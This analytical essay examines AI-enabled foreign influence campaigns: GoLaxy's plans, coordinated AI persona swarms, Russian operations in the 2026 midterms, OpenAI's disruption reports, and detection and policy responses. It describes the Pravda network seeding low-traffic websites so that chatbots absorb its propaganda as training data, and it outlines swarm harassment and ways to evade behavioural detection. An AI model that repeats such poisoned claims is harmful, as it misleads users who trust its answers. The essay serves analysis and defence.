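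Fake accounts have an advantage over Chen and colleagues' chatbot because people can see their comments under a news story without agreeing to take part. But comments are usually short and read in passing. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found AI conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, even though participants had been asked to read the message. An operator can therefore influence many people weakly with comments or a few people more strongly with conversations. Generative AI makes both methods cheaper, but it does not give people more time or patience for either.

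Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. That is a reason to doubt claims of large effects, but a weaker reason to rule out small ones, because an ordinary opinion poll could not detect a shift of a quarter of a point.

Propagandists may also be able to get around the delivery problem by reaching people through chatbots they already consult. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect them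 as training data. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention, and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post.

### Faking a crowd

Most of the experiments above pair one persuader with one listener, but a network of personas can do harm without winning any arguments, which is probably the best reply to the delivery problem. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate across platforms and adapt to the responses they get, with little human supervision. Such a swarm could post and like the same view in many different communities until it looked like the majority opinion. People often take their cue from what others seem to think, so they might change their minds without reading a good argument.

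A swarm could also harass people. If thousands of apparently independent accounts abuse a journalist until she stops writing, the operation has succeeded even though average opinion has not changed. A swarm could also flood a discussion with so much material that people give up on it. Neither tactic requires much persuasive skill or a psychological profile.

GoLaxy's plans fit this account fairly well. For example, it proposed posting comments beneath anti-China accounts in Hong Kong, which could have worked simply by making those accounts look contested.

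So far the argument is better developed than the evidence for it. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and their users behave. It is well established that repeating a claim makes people more likely to think it true, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how generative AI could strengthen campaigns that now paste the same message across many accounts. But finding a claim familiar is different from believing that most people agree with it, and a test of repetition alone does not cover an AI swarm that also adapts and argues back.

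There is a little evidence against the argument's further claim that people will pass on what a swarm tells them. Costello and colleagues asked their participants to write mock social media posts after talking with the models. Models that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on the posts, while models that promoted one had little, even though they had raised belief in it. This is only a hint that false beliefs spread less readily than the argument assumes, because people may be more careful about what they write in a study than about what they share with friends.

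## What did the authors want done, and what came of it?

Goldstein and Benson put all their recommendations into one paragraph near the end of the essay. It is about a hundred words long in the text that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. They call for a coordinated response and assign four jobs:

- Academic researchers should map how AI, open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources) and online influence campaigns combine to serve hostile states.
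- The Defense Department should target foreign influence networks, as part of a government effort to disrupt the infrastructure behind them.
- The FBI should work closely with digital platforms to identify and counter false personas.
- The private sector should speed up its work on detecting AI-generated content.

The essay's recommendations are brief, even for a newspaper piece. Goldstein and Benson do not explain what "targeting" a network would involve. They mention AI developers only as part of the private sector, and do not say which requests their models should refuse or what the companies should disclose. The largest omission is that the Trump administration had dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that warned the public about foreign influence. The New York Times included this in its news report on the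 same files. Without it, a reader of the essay could think that the FBI only needed to be urged to act.

### The FBI and the missing teams

After Russia's 2016 influence campaign, the first Trump administration created an FBI task force to investigate foreign deception and share its findings with state officials and social media companies. The bureau quietly closed it early in Trump's second term, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. CISA, which advises on the security of election systems, lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation.

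The cuts continued after the essay came out. Later in August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the spy agencies' hub for tracking foreign influence campaigns. Her office has since spread many of the center's duties among other units.

Some federal capacity remains. Gabbard chose two officials to coordinate the agencies' monitoring of threats to the 2026 elections, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*, and her spokesperson said Congress was getting as many briefings as in earlier election years. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how any finding would reach local election officials now that CISA had shrunk. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence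 easier* (October 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening. American agencies can presumably still find a foreign persona, but they have fewer ways to share what they find, and sharing it was the point of the FBI recommendation.

Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that the administration justified the cuts by saying the programmes curtailed free speech. Republicans argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work had suppressed conservatives in particular. The objection deserves an answer, because although an FBI tip is not an order, a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to ignore it. If agents mistake a real American for a foreign persona, the company may silence someone with constitutional rights.

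The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Warner said in Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber, intel chiefs confident in election security but AI-manipulated content poses challenges* (2024) that the Biden administration froze its contact with platforms for months while the case was pending. In June 2024 the Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not settle when informing a platform becomes pressuring it.

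One reply to the objection is that officials can tell a company who runs an account without asking it to remove an opinion. The FBI could, for example, give the company evidence that Chinese police run a profile, and the company could then apply its own rules against fake accounts. This works well for the kind of persona GoLaxy proposed, but less well for Russian campaigns that spread their stories through American influencers, some of whom are paid and some of whom may simply agree with what they repost.

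The Defense Department's job is harder to assess, because "targeting" could mean anything from monitoring a network to taking its servers offline. The Record reported that staff at US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency had instructions to watch for foreign adversaries discussing American elections. Both organizations were also expected to revive their joint election security group, although their new chief had testified a few weeks earlier that he did not know whether it would return. These efforts would cover monitoring, but an attack on GoLaxy's systems would be much riskier, since Beijing could retaliate against American companies. It might also achieve little, because fake accounts are cheap and sit on other companies' platforms.

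### Foreign influence in the 2026 midterms

Before the vote on 3 November, people familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was the most aggressive foreign power and was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. China-backed efforts focused on races relevant to US-China policy, while Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system. Officials also worried that foreign operators would use American chatbots to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere, but it was not clear that anyone was doing so yet.

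NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) gives a well-documented example. In October, a month-old X account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Fifteen apparent bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings that had spread the operation's stories before also posted one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones.

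AI probably made the videos cheaper to make and more convincing, but they got their audience from established influencers. University and commercial researchers publicly exposed the operation, doing much of what Goldstein and Benson wanted from the FBI. Neither NPR nor Drozdiak reported a network of AI personas holding conversations with voters or any activity by GoLaxy.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described "a pretty robust influence environment" but saw no sign that foreign states could interfere with voting itself. No official assessment of the influence campaigns seems to be public yet. After the election, the monitoring company Open Measures found in *After the Vote* that there were many rumours of fraud, mostly from accounts and communities that had pushed similar stories about earlier elections. The rumours lost much of their force once Trump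 said he was willing to accept the results.

### What AI companies found on their own services

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is close to a second GoLaxy leak. It describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs. The model refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

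The user's other reports describe a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One claims that 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mention equivalent teams elsewhere. The provincial teams had supposedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or the models, and an official who reports on a unit's achievements has some of the same reasons to exaggerate as a GoLaxy salesman. But OpenAI's investigators found matching material online, including a rare hashtag the user had mentioned, a clumsy Japanese phrase for "right-wing symbiont". No one has produced outside corroboration as good as this for GoLaxy's alleged campaign in Hong Kong.

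The episode suggests that safeguards at American developers can make an operation less convenient but cannot stop it. An operator whom ChatGPT turns away can download a model and run it where no company can refuse the request or close the account. OpenAI learned about this campaign only because the user used ChatGPT for the paperwork. A more careful operator would have kept everything on a local model and left OpenAI no record. Company reports are therefore weak evidence of how common such operations are.

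The Takaichi campaign also did badly. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and found that the campaign's most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. In another update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 per cent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

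Harassment may have worked better. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. Operators said they had provoked one of them, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not verify the complaints, but in November 2025 it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that searches for Hui brought up impostors instead.

*Beijing's Foreign Influence Tactics, Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Meta took down a China-linked network of 154 Facebook accounts and 23 Pages that targeted Taiwan and had about 93,000 followers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. This is one of the closer matches to the essay's account of personas targeting a chosen individual, though it falls short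 of a conversation that adapts to the target. Drozdiak reported that OpenAI disclosed in October a Russian operation that had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire people who did not know whom they were working for.

The essay also leaves out propaganda that reaches people through chatbots, which better detection of AI-written posts would not stop. Drozdiak cites a test by CASM Technology, a research company, in which chatbots presented a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

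### Detecting AI text and detecting campaigns

Goldstein and Benson end their case for detecting synthetic content with the line "If we can't identify it, we can't stop it." But a defender mainly needs to identify the operation behind the content, which is quite a different task.

It is difficult to recognise a two-line comment as AI-written because a detector has so little text to work with. Even a perfect detector would flag the many ordinary people who use a chatbot to translate or tidy up a post, and would miss a paid influencer who writes every word. The essay's recommendation suits video better, because a fake recording of a candidate is false evidence and it helps viewers to know that AI made it.

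OpenAI can sometimes prove that ChatGPT wrote a post by comparing the post with its own records. In one Russian case, it found that a user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and it traced six of them to different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since ChatGPT had generated all six, OpenAI reasonably concluded that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI. If an operation runs its model locally, nobody outside it can check posts against records in this way.

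Groups of accounts leave other traces. OpenAI connected the anti-Takaichi accounts partly because many were created in late October and shared the same memes and odd hashtag. It also found five accounts impersonating Hui Bo on the social network Bluesky, all created on 5 December 2024. Doublethink Lab relied partly on similar traces to link accounts to GoLaxy. These methods work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges with a model.

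Behavioural detection could get harder as well. People using the accounts in OpenAI's June report had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Better software could also stagger when accounts open or vary what they post. Investigators know most about the operators who made mistakes. Still, a campaign has to coordinate something, such as a target or a message, and investigators can look for that.

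### Research with less access to data

The platforms hold most of the evidence about how accounts behave. In an October 2025 podcast, Rozenshtein and colleagues said detection had become harder, and pointed to cuts in the platforms' integrity teams and the breakdown of collaboration between the groups that used to work on the problem. But in their essay, Goldstein and Benson ask for cooperation as if the people who would provide it were still in place.

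Researchers can get around some of the limits. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about 11 stories that Storm-1516 invented about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Access to posts on X has become more expensive and difficult, so the Clemson team mostly used tools that only count them. The false Russian claim that Zelenskyy's wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery was easy to follow because almost nobody had mentioned him and Cartier together before. On average, an invented story accounted for about 8 per cent of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

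That is a large share for a fabrication, although it measures attention, not belief. The method would be much less useful against the "rational" comments GoLaxy proposed for Hong Kong, which would support an existing opinion and so introduce no new word to count. Researchers would need the posts themselves and information about the accounts.

Issue One's *Flood the Gap* recommends a law giving vetted academics and nonprofits access to platform data, along with legal protection for researchers who collect public posts. The main objection is privacy, since researchers would be gathering the same kind of material that GoLaxy collects. To address this, Issue One proposes vetting the institutions and attaching privacy guidelines. Without measures like these, the mapping that Goldstein and Benson call urgent will depend heavily on leaks and on what companies choose to publish.

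### Sanctions, audits and export controls

Other writers have proposed different remedies in response to GoLaxy and similar cases. Ohlberg favours sanctions on the companies and checks on research partnerships. Such checks fit GoLaxy well because it began in a state research institute.

The US government does not appear to have taken any public action against GoLaxy by name. It could add the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements on exports to listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Sugon, a GoLaxy shareholder, is already on the list. In August, Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a letter asking the department to finish a rule, proposed in 2024, that would restrict American support for foreign intelligence and security agencies. Such measures could make American technology and expertise harder to get, but they would not stop a company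 from using a Chinese model it has already downloaded.

James Rubin, a former head of the Global Engagement Center, and Darian Vuicza argued for a more institutional response in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025. According to Detector Media's *Artificial intelligence is intensifying the disinformation war*, they want the government to restore the bodies it cut, set up new ones to monitor AI-generated messaging, and audit the models that produce it. Restoring the old teams would fill a gap that Goldstein and Benson did not address, but it would also revive the dispute over free speech. Audits could improve American models but would do little to constrain a Chinese police unit running its own copy of Qwen. Rubin and Vuicza also say GoLaxy can tailor millions of messages to American lawmakers and public figures, which is more than the leaked files establish.

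In their 2026 policy paper, Benson and Goldstein recommend stricter American export controls on computer chips. Their evidence comes from leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers wanted language models to combine data on people's locations, browsing and social ties to predict who might cause trouble. In the 2024 files, they complain of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the processors that AI needs. They then moved towards older techniques and looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia chips they had. Benson and Goldstein infer that the existing export controls slowed the work.

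This recommendation is much more developed than anything in the essay. They expect Beijing to find workarounds and argue only that delay gives democracies time to prepare. Their evidence is mostly the timing of events at one company, and they acknowledge that demand for chips within China was surging in the same period. They also report that when Washington relaxed the rules, Beijing blocked Chinese firms' orders to promote domestic chips, so American policy is only one influence on supply.

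Chip controls would probably work better against Geedge than against GoLaxy. Modelling a whole population's behaviour takes enormous computing power, far more than writing short political comments. The police teams in OpenAI's report were apparently already trying out models that could write such comments.
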